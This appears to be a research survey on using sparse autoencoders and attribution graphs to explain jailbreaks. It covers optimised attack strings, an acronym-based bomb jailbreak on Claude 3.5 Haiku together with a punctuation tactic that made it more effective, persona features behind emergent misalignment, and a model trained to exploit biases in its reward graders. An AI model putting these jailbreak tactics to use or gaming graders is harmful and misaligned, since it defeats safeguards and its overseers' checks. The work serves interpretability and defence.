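But steering can restore refusal whether the attack worked through the features or the reconstruction error. Suppose a later layer refuses when some quantity computed from the activation is above 2, and an attack lowers it from 4 to 1 entirely through the reconstruction error. Steering that adds 2 brings it to 3, and the model refuses again, although the features had no part in the attack. Across 13 Gemma Scope SAEs, neither the number of active features (L0) nor the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) reliably predicted the steering trade-off, which is less surprising given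 that the defence adds the reconstruction error back.

### Throwing the error away

Splicing an SAE into a model keeps the features and discards the error. Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this as a defence on six models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families, with 2 to 70 billion parameters. They spliced one SAE into a middle layer of each model and used two programs, GCG and BEAST, to add optimised strings to about 218 harmful requests. Each program produced separate strings for the original model and for the version with the SAE.

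GCG strings built for each version had a median attack success rate of 55.0% on the original models and 19.05% on those with an SAE. With BEAST strings, the medians were 19.35% and 9.7%. Splicing in an SAE removes the SAE's reconstruction error, so the attacks may have relied on that error, but the lower success rates alone do not establish this.

The paper's controls complicate this. Saiyed and colleagues also ran the harmful requests without the added string, and splicing roughly halved compliance with those too. The averages below are for GCG attacks across the six models.

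| Prompt | Original models | With an SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request alone | 30.9% | 16.0% |
| With a string built for the original model | 59.4% | 17.5% |
| With a string built for the SAE version | 26.8% | 23.2% |

Strings built for the original models raised the attack success rate by 28.5 points on those models, but by only 1.5 points once the SAE was spliced in. Splicing therefore made the strings less effective, as well as making the models comply less in general. It lowered the success rate by 41.9 points with these strings and by 14.9 points, about a third as much, with no string.

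The same control undermines the headline result for BEAST. Adding BEAST's strings to the requests lowered the original models' average compliance from 30.9% to 20.4%. Because the attack didn't work on these models, a defence against it provides little evidence about how attacks work.

Saiyed and colleagues also varied the number of active features. They took strings built for the original Gemma 2 9B, where they succeeded 77.3% of the time, and tried them on versions with different SAEs. The strings succeeded 0.9% of the time with an average of 11 active features per token, 14.4% with 68, and 21.2% with 310. This pattern doesn't favour one explanation over the others. A sparser SAE usually discards more of the activation, which would lower success if the strings depended on the discarded part, but it also disturbs the model more and does more damage to its abilities.

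### Why splicing stops optimised strings

The strings may plausibly have relied on activity that the SAE discards, since SAE training data contains almost no similar text and few features are likely to suit them. But if splicing in the SAE only removed the string's effect, harmful requests should succeed about as often with a string as without one. With an SAE at layer 5 of Gemma 2 9B, 12.2% succeeded without a string and only 0.9% succeeded with one. The reconstructed string itself seems to have reduced compliance, perhaps by disrupting how the model processes the request.

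The strings are fragile, so any disturbance of similar size might also have broken them. GCG strings built for one of the original models worked on another at a median rate of only 8.75%. Saiyed and colleagues also cite a defence, Smoothed Embeddings, which cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 94% to 0% by adding random noise near the model's input. This defence doesn't use an SAE or target the part of the activation that an SAE would discard.

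They didn't compare the SAE with another disturbance of the same size. A fair choice would be Lee and Heimersheim's baseline, the difference between two unrelated activations, scaled to match the SAE's error. If this baseline stopped as many jailbreak strings, there would be little reason to think that the part the SAE discards had a special role.

Splicing may also make the models less capable of giving a harmful answer. Saiyed and colleagues report no test of general ability, and two of their results are reasons to suspect this. Compliance dropped even without any string, and their judges disagreed on a set of 1,500 ready-made jailbreak prompts.

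| How the judge decides | Original models | With an SAE |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 23.2% | 16.0% |
| WildGuard classifier | 44.8% | 41.4% |
| Absence of refusal phrases | 96.0% | 96.9% |

A less capable model might still try to answer but give less harmful answers, which would lower the first two figures and leave the third unchanged. But the differences are small compared with the uncertainty in each figure. Lost ability also can't be the whole explanation, because splicing raised Llama 8B's compliance with plain harmful requests from 18.8% to 26.1%. In that model, the SAE seems to have weakened refusal.

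Fragile strings and some loss of ability can together explain most of these results, without any special role for the error. The experiment also provides good evidence that jailbreaks can work through the features. After splicing, later layers receive only the reconstruction, so any attack that still succeeds must work through the features at that layer. In the spliced Gemma 2 9B, 1.8% of harmful requests succeeded alone and 38.1% succeeded with a string built for that version. Strings built for the spliced versions also raised success in the other two Gemma models, though not in the Llama or Mistral models. Judging by WildGuard, the ready-made jailbreaks were only slightly less effective once the error was removed.

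An attack that works through the learned features may still activate them in combinations that make no sense to a reader. Saiyed and colleagues argue that attack strings share a common set of features, but their overlap figures aren't good evidence that any features are specific to attacks. Pairs of attack strings had an average overlap of 0.36 (the number of features active on both, divided by the number active on either), and pairs of random texts overlapped nearly as much, at 0.33. The overlap between attack strings and random texts was only 0.09.

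Cui, Shen and Yang (2026) also tested the role of reconstruction error in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*. In one test that held refusal features on, they found that most of the behaviour that returned came through the error. The test doesn't show how often ordinary jailbreaks depend on it.

### Exchanging the two parts

A more direct test would combine the reconstruction from one prompt with the error from another. When an attack adds a wrapper or a string, the tokens of the request and the formatting tokens before the reply appear in both the plain prompt and the attacked one. At those tokens, a researcher could build two mixed activations:

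x̂ (attacked) + error (plain)

x̂ (plain) + error (attacked)

If the model still answered when given the first mixture, the change in the features would be enough for the attack to work. If it answered when given the second, the change in the error would be enough. An attack that needed both changes would fail in both cases. None of these studies tried this exchange.

The exchange would be most informative at a layer where the information about refusal has already reached the formatting tokens, because later layers can also draw on the wrapper's own tokens, which have no counterpart in the plain prompt. Mixing parts of two activations could itself disturb the model. Repeating the exchange with harmless requests in the same wrappers would show how much of any change in the replies came from the mixing.

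## How much of a successful jailbreak can a feature-level explanation cover?

Knowing which part of an activation an attack changes doesn't explain how that change leads to a harmful reply. For that, researchers have to trace how features affect one another between the prompt and the next token. The most detailed published trace of a jailbreak, from Anthropic, gave a plausible account of why Claude 3.5 Haiku began to answer a disguised request, but left out a key part of why the model then stopped.

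### Transcoders, attribution graphs and error nodes

An SAE describes an activation at one point in a model but not how the model computed it. Transcoders, which use features to predict an MLP's output from its input, help researchers trace that computation. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer version, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The feature strengths a and the predicted MLP output ŷ at layer ℓ are

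a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

Here x(ℓ) is the residual stream, E(ℓ) is the encoder for layer ℓ, and D(1→ℓ) is the decoder from the features of layer 1 to the MLP output of layer ℓ.

Replacing all the MLPs with these predictions gives a replacement model. The largest one built for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features and chose the same next token as the original half the time. The test was fairly hard because it used only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. Its average reconstruction error was 21.7% with 235 features active per token, while the research model's was 11.5% with 88 active.

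To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the missing part, y − ŷ, back at every layer and token. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. The corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, however good or bad the features are, because the correction supplies whatever they missed.

An attribution graph maps the corrected model's computation. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the likely next tokens. The link from node s to node t has the value

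contribution of s to t = strength of s × weight from s to t

The input to a feature is the sum of these contributions, so a researcher can trace the reply back to the prompt. An error node contributes to later nodes but has no incoming links, so the trace ends there. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* describes error nodes that have the same role in graphs built from SAEs.

Two scores measure how much of a graph the features account for. *Completeness* is the share of the nodes' inputs that doesn't come from errors, with more weight on nodes that matter more to the output. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) defines *replacement* as the share of influence that runs from the prompt to the output entirely through features. Replacement is stricter because influence is lost at each link in a path. If 20% of the input to every node comes from errors,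 completeness is 0.8, but a path with two links keeps 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the influence, and a path with four links keeps 0.41.

One example graph for the research model had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With ordinary transcoders, which need longer paths because each covers a single layer, the scores for the same prompt were 0.78 and 0.37. These scores are for ordinary text, and they could be much lower on a jailbreak.

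Ameisen and colleagues give one example in which the features clearly missed most of the activity that led to a correct refusal. Someone asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, in scrambled letters and mixed capitals, to write a program that searches for passwords. The model refused, and refusal-related features were active just before its reply. But almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, which represent activity the features miss, so the researchers couldn't trace what had activated the refusal-related features. They found this unsurprising because the prompt was so unlike typical text. A successful attack could presumably also work through activity that the features miss.

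### How Claude 3.5 Haiku began to comply and then stopped

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied this method to a jailbreak that partly works. The user asks Claude 3.5 Haiku to put together the first letters of "Babies Outlive Mustard Block" and explain how to make what they spell, and tells it to answer at once. The model writes "BOMB", names some ingredients in one sentence, and then says that it can't give detailed instructions. When asked directly how to make a bomb, it refuses immediately.

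In the graph for the direct request, features for "bomb" and "make" activate features for making a bomb. These activate features for dangerous and harmful requests, which lead to a refusal. In the graph for the jailbreak, the model extracts each initial separately. Each letter adds to the probability of the output "BOMB", but the model never combines the letters into the concept of a bomb. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't identify the word it is spelling until it has written it. About 10% of the model's attempts are misspelled, as something like "BOMBO" or "BOMH", which fits this account.

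That conclusion still rests partly on not finding a feature. In a different case study, where the model seemed to be just guessing the answer to a calculation, Lindsey and colleagues warn that it might be doing computation their method can't detect. The same warning applies here. A linear probe for the concept of a bomb, applied to the tokens before the reply, would provide a useful independent check.

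After writing "BOMB", the model could recognise the request, but it continues. The graphs for the next few words show mostly copying and grammar, with no strong path towards refusal. Attribution graphs include only active features, so they can't show why the refusal features stayed inactive. Lindsey and colleagues therefore searched by hand for relevant features and found two plausible ones on the word "BOMB", at about 30% and 10% of their highest strength on the direct request. They suggest that the model had registered the topic and the request for instructions but hadn't yet connected them. When it wrote "To make a bomb", the features for making a bomb rose to roughly 80% of their strength on the direct request.

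By then the model was in the middle of a sentence. Just before it named the first ingredient, it still avoided giving the instructions in about 30% of continuations. After the first ingredient, it almost always kept listing more until the clause or sentence ended. In the graph, features for the start of a new sentence then combined with features for harmful requests to produce "However".

The researchers tested these explanations by changing features in the original model.

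| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Activate a "make a bomb" feature on the word "BOMB" | The model can refuse immediately |
| Activate more general "bomb" features there | The chance of refusal rises to 6% at most |
| Switch off "new sentence" features, attention frozen | The model mostly refuses without saying "However" |
| Switch off "new sentence" features, attention free to change | The model goes on complying |

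The first two results are good evidence that the specific idea of making a bomb matters more to refusal than the topic. However, the researchers restored refusal by setting the feature to ten times its later natural strength. As with the steering defences, this doesn't prove that the feature's absence caused the model to comply.

The last two results show a gap in the graph. Switching off the "new sentence" features prevented refusal only when attention could change in response, so these features apparently act mainly by changing attention. An attribution graph treats attention patterns as fixed, so it would omit this effect even if the transcoder had no reconstruction error.

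The account did lead to a correct prediction. If the model needs a new sentence to start refusing, asking it not to use punctuation should delay the refusal. Adding that request made the jailbreak somewhat more effective.

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases the graphs capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. They also chose which cases to present, so this jailbreak may be easier to explain than most and may not resemble the others. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2025) reports that probes for jailbreak success transferred poorly between families of attack, which suggests that different attacks use different mechanisms.

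### Tracing jailbreaks on Llama 2

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) applied attribution graphs to more jailbreaks, but with a much weaker dictionary. They trained transcoders on Llama-2-7B-chat, a 2023 model, and built graphs for its first six layers. They compared 30 attacks with harmless prompts and counted four as successful. The reply to one of those four opened with "As a responsible and ethical AI language", which usually begins a refusal, but they report that it went on to give technical content.

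On ten prompts, Wagle and colleagues measured how far the transcoder version's predictions were from the original model's, using KL divergence, which is zero when the two sets of predictions are identical. It was 0.0014 with error nodes and 46.96 without them. They take this as proof that a faithful graph needs error nodes, and it also shows how little their features explain by themselves. Without error nodes, the predictions were much worse than giving every token the same probability. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so equal probabilities would score at most ln(32,000), or about 10.4, by the usual definition.

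The result shows that an attribution graph can reproduce a model's output almost perfectly even when its features explain very little. We can't infer from it how much a good dictionary would miss, because each of these transcoders had only 4,096 features, the same as the number of dimensions in the residual stream.

Wagle and colleagues also switched off the three features that had become most active in each successful attack. Refusal didn't return in any of the four cases, but with so few cases, the true rate of restoring refusal this way could still be as high as about 50%. The three features made up only about 15% of the new feature activity, so the attacks could have worked through other features, the reconstruction error or later layers.

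None of these studies reports replacement scores for a set of successful jailbreaks, so the share of a typical attack that the features account for is unknown.

### Persona features in GPT-4o

An SAE trained on ordinary text can still reveal something important about harmful behaviour, as OpenAI showed with GPT-4o. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) examines how fine-tuning a model on bad advice about a single subject, such as car maintenance, can make it malicious in general. For example, when asked for quick ways to make money, one fine-tuned version suggested robbing a bank.

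Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the GPT-4o base model, using part of its pretraining data. They ran the chat model on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning, and picked the 1,000 features whose average strength rose most. They then added each feature's direction to the original model's activations to see whether it caused malicious replies, and narrowed the list to ten.

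A "toxic persona" feature was the most effective. In ordinary text, it activates most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o malicious, and subtracting it suppressed malicious behaviour in the fine-tuned models. The change in the feature's strength also separated every misaligned model examined from every aligned one. Its strength rose when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, before any malicious replies appeared on the standard test.

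The same feature responds to jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character without rules. Its highest activation in a prompt distinguished these jailbreaks from harmless instructions with an AUROC of 0.96, and from other jailbreaks with an AUROC of 0.93. The feature is therefore limited as a general detector, since it usually responds less strongly to other kinds of jailbreak. The 0.96 might partly reflect length, because a long role-play prompt gives the feature more chances to reach a high value than a short instruction does.

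This success is consistent with the earlier evidence of gaps. Villains and toxic speech are common in pretraining text, so a large dictionary is likely to have features for them. Refusals of user requests are much rarer there, and Lindsey and colleagues found very few refusal features in dictionaries trained only on pretraining data. A persona also tends to persist over a long passage, so averaging over many tokens and prompts can reveal it even if the SAE reconstructs some tokens badly, whereas the bomb jailbreak depended on what was active at one word.

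Wang and colleagues call their case a "relatively straightforward auditing scenario". They already knew what misbehaviour to look for, and had prompts and an automatic grader that detected it easily. They compared a model before and after a short, narrow round of fine-tuning, so the misaligned features were likely to be among those that changed most. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona feature still came 58th, but two of the ten misaligned features weren't in the top 1,000. Someone investigating a new jailbreak may have only one prompt and no idea what to look for.

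The aim was also more modest than a full explanation, because finding one feature that can control a behaviour doesn't require the dictionary to capture everything else that contributes to it.

Lindsey and colleagues describe a similar success with a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases in the systems that score its replies. A transcoder trained only on pretraining text had a feature for those biases. The feature fired on all 100 short conversations tested, but on only one of the same messages without the chat format. Here too, the transcoder's training text covered the relevant concept, because it included documents about the biases.

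*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) also lists features for jailbroken personas among those that best distinguish instructions to behave harmfully from instructions to help people. These features appear both in an SAE trained on single tokens and in one trained on averages over whole conversation turns.

### What it means when no safety feature fires

If no safety-related feature appears to fire during a jailbreak, the model may not have detected the danger, or the relevant activity may be in the autoencoder's reconstruction error, as with the scrambled password request, or in the attention patterns. A feature may also fire too weakly to notice, fire a few words later than expected, or have a label that nobody connects with safety.

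Splitting can also mean that no single feature represents the concept. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve.

How much a clean result should reassure us depends on how often the method finds a problem when there is one. Suppose the chance of a problem is p, the method detects a fraction d of real problems, and it never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance of a problem is

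p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

If the initial chance of a problem is 10% and the method detects a quarter of problems, finding nothing lowers that chance only to 7.7%. If the method detects 90% of problems, finding nothing lowers it to 1.1%. The detection rate for real jailbreaks is unknown, and the share of prompts on which graphs gave insight is not an estimate of it. Lindsey and colleagues judge that failing to find a problem with their present methods would justify only a "very modest update" towards thinking a model safe.

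An inactive feature is better evidence when researchers know how it behaves elsewhere. In the bomb case, the features for making a bomb fired strongly on the direct request and again later in the reply, and activating one of them on the word "BOMB" could produce a refusal. Their inactivity on that word is therefore stronger evidence than the inactivity of a feature chosen by its label. The evidence would be stronger still if the reconstruction error on that word were small and a linear probe also detected nothing.

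### What outsiders can inspect

Anthropic and OpenAI could run these experiments because they had access to their own models' weights and activations. An outsider who can only send prompts to a closed model can't calculate feature strengths or reconstruction errors, or switch a feature on. Anthropic published interactive versions of its graphs, so others can examine its interpretation of the prompts they cover, but they can't make a graph for a new jailbreak. They can still use prompts to test some predictions about behaviour, such as the effect of forbidding punctuation.

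Outsiders can do much more when a model's weights are open. Besides their SAEs, McDougall and colleagues released single-layer transcoders for every layer of Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters. But they released cross-layer transcoders, the kind used on Claude, only for the models with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) describes free software for building attribution graphs and changing the features in them. Its developers tested the software on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

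These tools would let outsiders measure, across hundreds of jailbreaks, the share of influence that passes through error nodes. Lindsey and colleagues point out that jailbreaks often work on one model and not another, so the results might not carry over to a closed model. Only the developer could repeat the measurement there.

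## Can the gaps be closed?

The gaps have different causes, so no single repair is likely to close them all. Better training text can supply a missing feature, but a feature that responds too weakly may need a different loss. Researchers have tested repairs on physics papers, Russian web pages, financial filings and short medical sentences. None of these experiments used jailbreaks, so any benefit against attacks is an inference.

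### Searching for text about a rare concept

It is hard to build a dictionary large enough for every rare concept, but researchers who know which subject they need to cover can train an SAE on text where that subject's concepts are common. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) call this a specialised SAE in *Decoding Dark Matter*. They start from a small set of examples, search the language model's pretraining text for similar passages, and fine-tune a general SAE on those passages.

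The main test used a general SAE with 16,000 features for Gemma 2B. Example text from physics papers, 9,200 tokens in total, was used to find 13.9 million tokens of related web text. With the same number of active features, splicing the specialised SAE into the model harmed prediction on physics papers less than splicing in an SAE fine-tuned on general web text. Searching by meaning worked better than searching by keyword, which did especially badly when tested on physics instructions instead of papers. Training repeatedly on the original examples helped on papers but hurt on instructions, probably because the SAE had learned the format of the examples.

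Muhamed and colleagues also tested whether the added features help stop a classifier from relying on gender. The classifier, built on Pythia-70M, had been trained only on male professors and female nurses, so it could use gender to tell the professions apart. They removed features linked to gender, then measured accuracy on the worst-performing of the four combinations of gender and profession. Accuracy was 76.0% with general SAEs and 88.5% with specialised ones. Retraining the classifier afterwards almost erased the difference (89.0% against 89.5%).

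The difference remained after retraining when the researchers first cut the general dictionaries to an eighth of their size, which removed many of the features. Accuracy was 57.1% with the general SAEs and 88.5% with the specialised ones. Specialised training therefore seems most useful when the dictionary lacks the features. But the researchers used labelled examples from all four groups to choose which features to remove, and someone facing a new problem may not have such labels.

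Even within one subject, ordinary training minimises the average loss, so the rarest concepts count for little. Muhamed and colleagues also tried a tilted loss, which gives more weight to the worst examples:

tilted loss = (1/t) × ln(average of e^(t × loss))

If two examples have losses of 1 and 3, their ordinary average is 2. The tilted loss is 2.43 at t = 1 and 2.93 at t = 10, and it approaches 3 as t grows. With tilting, the physics SAEs had features for more of the rare tokens. But training can be slower and less stable, and the broader features give less precise control. In a tiny test model, the average error rose slightly as the largest errors fell.

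For jailbreaks, the starting examples could be known attacks. However, the search can return only text from the pretraining data, which probably includes plenty of role-play and fiction but hardly any optimised strings.

### Letting the model write the training text

A dictionary may also learn features that reflect its training text more than the model. To avoid this, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, prompted each model with only the start-of-text token, had it generate about 100 million tokens, and trained TopK SAEs on the output. They counted a feature as fake if it fired on more than 10% of a sample of random tokens. In five of seven models, the new SAEs had a smaller share of fake features than SAEs trained on web text. Classifiers using the new SAEs' reconstructions were also more accurate in 12 of 18 comparisons.

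The features were less reproducible, however. In all five models compared, two runs with different seeds shared fewer features when trained on generated text than when trained on the Pile, though the differences were small (9% against 11% for Llama 3.1 8B). Cho and colleagues suspect that the generated text wasn't varied enough. The opening tokens of Gemma 2B's texts covered only 0.4% of its vocabulary.

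Training a sparse autoencoder on text the model itself generates requires no outside data and might reduce the number of misleading features. It seems poorly suited to jailbreaks, because a model writing freely will seldom produce the prompts an attacker would. Cho and colleagues also left out chat models, so we can't draw conclusions about refusal from their results.

### A second SAE for the error

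Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, leave the existing SAE as it is and train a much smaller one on its error. The second SAE reads the same activation x but tries to predict only x − x̂:

ê = D′σ(E′x + b′)

loss = ‖(x − x̂) − ê‖² + λS

combined reconstruction = x̂ + ê

Here D′, E′ and b′ belong to the second SAE, and S is its sparsity penalty. The second SAE has no decoder offset, so it changes nothing when none of its features fire.

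In the two-dimensional example, the SAE lost part of the activation (4, 3) because only the stronger of two features could fire. The method, called SAE Boost, would recover that part with a second SAE, which can fire a feature of its own. Its feature along (0.8, −0.6) would fire at 0.8 × 4 − 0.6 × 3 = 1.4 and return (1.12, −0.84), exactly the missing part.

SAE Boost trains a second SAE on the first one's reconstruction error. If the first SAE reconstructs an activation exactly but describes it wrongly, the error is zero and SAE Boost can't correct the description.

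Koriagin and colleagues gave the second SAE 1,024 features, of which about five are active at a time, and trained it on a billion tokens per subject. The table shows the share of variance explained in Qwen 2.5 7B. Full fine-tuning means continuing to train the original SAE on the new subject.

| Test text | Original SAE | With a second SAE | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 57.1% | 71.6% | 83.7% |
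| Russian web pages | 45.5% | 72.5% | 82.9% |
| UN debates | 69.3% | 77.4% | 85.0% |
| General web text | 71.9% | 71.7–71.9% | 44.8–51.7% |

Full fine-tuning covered each subject best but ruined the SAE for general text. On chats, fine-tuning closed about half the gap for detectors of harmful intent. The loss on general text might be acceptable for an SAE used only on chats, but a jailbreak can put its request inside almost any kind of text.

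The main drawback of a second SAE is how much training data it needs. When trained on fewer than 100 million tokens, it could lower the variance explained on general text by up to 31%, and this interference became negligible only after about 200 million tokens. If a jailbreak averages 200 tokens, that would take a million jailbreaks, about a hundred times as many as Suresh and colleagues used. A developer could generate that many automatically, but most of them might be variations on a few attacks.

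### Realigning the dictionary without training

Lim and colleagues propose a repair based on their account that new inputs rotate the model's main directions. It changes only the directions in the decoder. The encoder stays fixed, so the same features fire at the same strengths as before. The repair takes seconds and needs only a couple of thousand unlabelled prompts from the new source.

The first step is a rotation. Let U hold the r directions along which the dictionary's features are most concentrated, and V the r directions with the most energy in the new activations. The rotated dictionary is

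D̃ = V T Uᵀ D

From right to left, Uᵀ gives each feature's r components along the dictionary's old main directions, T rotates or reflects them, and V places the result along the model's new main directions. The method chooses the T that keeps D̃ closest to D, which a singular value decomposition gives directly: if UᵀDDᵀV = QΣRᵀ, then T = RQᵀ.

This step can erase differences between features. For example, when r is 1, the earlier dictionary with features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) has the main direction (0.6, 0.8), and the three features extend 0.6, 0.8 and 1 along it. If the new activations lie mostly along (1, 0), the rotated features are (0.6, 0), (0.8, 0) and (1, 0). The main directions match exactly, but all three features point the same way. A larger r preserves more, but the step always discards whatever lies outside the r directions.

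The second step refits the dictionary to the new activations. It chooses D and the offset c to minimise

average ‖x − Df − c‖² + λ₁‖(I − P)D‖² + λ₂‖D − D̃‖²

where P = VVᵀ is the projection onto the new main directions. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, the second penalises any part of a feature outside those directions, and the third keeps the dictionary near the rotated one. Because the strengths f are fixed, the minimum has an exact formula:

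D = P C B⁻¹ + (I − P) C (B + λ₁I)⁻¹

B is the covariance of the strengths plus λ₂I, and C is the covariance of the activations with the strengths plus λ₂D̃. In effect, the method runs two ridge regressions, with a heavier penalty outside the new main directions.

Lim and colleagues compared their method with most of the alternatives on the HaluEval prompts. The feature score below is the fall in the model's preference for a token when they remove the 32 most important features, divided by the change when they remove every feature. It can exceed 1 if the remaining features lower the model's preference for the token. The loss columns show the size of the change in prediction loss after splicing.

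| Repair (SAEs on HaluEval) | GPT-2 score | GPT-2 loss | Pythia-1.4B score | Pythia-1.4B loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.134 | 0.041 | 1.425 | 0.025 |
| Tilted loss | 0.987 | 0.040 | 1.762 | 0.029 |
| Model's own text | 1.082 | 0.028 | 1.678 | 0.051 |
| Second SAE | 1.243 | 0.045 | 1.830 | 0.017 |
| Fine-tuning on new text | 1.155 | 0.022 | 1.880 | 0.017 |
| Retraining on new text | 1.276 | 0.030 | 1.855 | 0.021 |
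| Realignment | 1.303 | 0.002 | 1.885 | 0.016 |

Realignment also changed loss the least on newer web pages and financial filings, and had the best feature score in all but one case. It took 0.5 seconds for GPT-2, compared with 39 minutes for retraining, and 2.9 seconds for Pythia, compared with four hours. The second SAE may have been at a disadvantage because Lim and colleagues trained it on 100 million tokens, half the number Koriagin and colleagues found it needed to avoid interference.

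The improvement isn't all due to the change of inputs, since realignment also raised the feature score on new samples of Pythia's ordinary training text, from 1.438 to 1.508. On a public SAE for Llama 3.1 8B, the HaluEval score rose only from 0.789 to 0.794. The second step was also less necessary than the theory suggests, since tuning selected the rotation alone in four of the six SAE settings, including all three for GPT-2.

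The fixed encoder limits how much realignment can help with jailbreaks, because the same features are active before and after it. If a "harmful request" feature is inactive on a jailbreak, it stays inactive. Realignment addresses features that contribute in the wrong direction, and it may make a feature's old label less accurate. Lim and colleagues checked for this in a few transcoder features linked to nationalities, first names and professions. On new HaluEval prompts, these features kept the sign of their direct effect on the output in 93% to 96% of cases.

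### Changing what the SAE is trained to do

A feature that responds too weakly needs a change in the encoder. Balogh (2026), in *A Symmetry-Matching Approach to Blind-Spot Reduction in Sparse Autoencoders*, trains on pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as a negation, a swapped number or a typo. For each pair, the response is the relative change in the feature strengths:

R = ‖f(changed) − f(original)‖ / ‖f(original)‖

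A penalty added to the usual loss measures how uneven the responses are within one kind of change:

unevenness = sum of |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| over all i and j / (2K² × average R)

K is the number of sentence pairs. Responses of 0.1 and 0.3 give an unevenness of 0.25, while two equal responses give zero, whether both are 0.2 or both are 0.01. Because the penalty can be zero even when the responses are weak, Balogh also reports the average of the weakest fifth.

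That average rose by 0.056 in GPT-2, 0.130 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.132 in Qwen 2.5 3B, with almost no change in reconstruction error. It roughly doubled for swapped numbers in Gemma, from 0.035 to 0.074. The extra computation is small, since the language model processes each pair only once, but someone has to decide which changes matter.

Stronger responses didn't always make the information easier to use. In Qwen, a probe for negation scored 1.00 AUROC on the raw activations and 0.85 on the ordinary SAE's features, and 0.91 after the new training. But in Gemma, a probe that distinguished left from right in radiology reports did worse with the new features. The method also carries a risk for jailbreak detection. A good detector should react when a harmless request becomes harmful and ignore a change of wrapper, but Balogh's method increases sensitivity to whichever changes are on its list, which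 included typos and synonyms.

Delisle and Tan tried a more general repair, removing PC1, the dominant direction, before training. This improved reconstruction by about a third in Qwen-2.5-7B but only slightly in the other models. The gain comes mostly from freed capacity, not from the extra number that the method stores for PC1. When they allowed one fewer active feature to compensate for that number, nearly all of the gain remained in Qwen, and 68% to 80% remained in three smaller models.

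### The attacker chooses last

An attacker can choose a prompt after the dictionary is fixed. Adding known jailbreaks to the training text lowers the average error on known jailbreaks, but an attacker needs only one prompt that the model obeys and the features don't capture. If a repaired dictionary covers 99% of possible variations on an attack, and each attempt has an independent 1% chance of landing in a gap, an attacker will find a gap within 100 attempts 63% of the time, and almost certainly within 500. The tilted loss and Balogh's penalty target the worst cases, but only those in the training data.

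Several results support this objection. Saiyed and colleagues showed that attackers can adapt optimised strings to a fixed SAE. Repairs also tend to help only on the kind of text they target. When Koriagin and colleagues used their chemistry, Russian and UN SAEs together, the SAEs explained 77.0% of the variance on UN debates, slightly less than the 77.4% with the UN SAE alone. When Muhamed and colleagues trained an SAE repeatedly on the same examples, it became worse on physics text in another format. Smith and colleagues saw no clear improvement when they added the harmful prompts used for their detectors to an SAE's fine-tuning text.

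However, a new attack may rely on concepts the model already has. To give a useful harmful answer, the model has to identify what the user wants, probably using the same concepts it uses elsewhere. A dictionary that covers those concepts well could then describe an attack absent from its training data by combining features, as in the New York City example. If so, developers should focus more on covering the model's concepts broadly than on collecting every jailbreak.

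Some held-out results fit the reply. Assogba and colleagues chose their features using only wrappers, but steering those features also helped against rewrites. Balogh found that training on one kind of change had little effect on the others, but training on many kinds together also helped with 72 kinds not used in training, with gains of similar size. The transfer was much weaker on real radiology reports, where the weakest responses rose by only 0.002 to 0.004. So variety in the training data seems to help with new kinds of change, but it helps less when the surrounding text is also new.

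The reply is more convincing for fluent jailbreaks than for optimised strings, which may activate familiar concepts in combinations that never occur in ordinary text. It also depends on the relevant concept being present when the monitor runs, and that concept was apparently absent at the start of the bomb jailbreak.

A direct test would be to train a second SAE on the error from wrapped requests, then repeat Smith and colleagues' reconstruction probe on rewrites and optimised strings. If the probe's performance dropped less on those too, the repair would extend beyond the attacks it was trained on. The tests of realignment can't settle this, because Lim and colleagues fitted, tuned and tested it on samples from the same source. Realignment is fast enough that a developer could respond soon after discovering an attack, but it needs enough examples of that attack and would not activate any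 silent features.

### When the training set is too narrow

Training on jailbreaks could also split the concept of harm further. Suppose a developer fine-tunes an SAE on harmful requests in 20 popular templates. Each template was extremely rare in web text but now appears in 5% of the prompts, which is easily enough for the SAE to learn a feature for it. If the templates never contain harmless requests, each template implies harm, as "labrador" implies "dog", and the sparsity penalty favours a single feature that combines the template with harm.

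If the directions h for "harmful request" and t for a template both have length 1 and are at right angles, a harmful request in that template has the activation h + t. Representing it with separate features takes a total strength of 2, while a single feature along (h + t)/√2 takes 1.41, so a penalty on total strength favors the single feature. A dictionary trained on 20 templates could therefore end up with 20 features for harmful requests in those templates and no general one. It would score well on those templates but might miss a harmful request in a new one.

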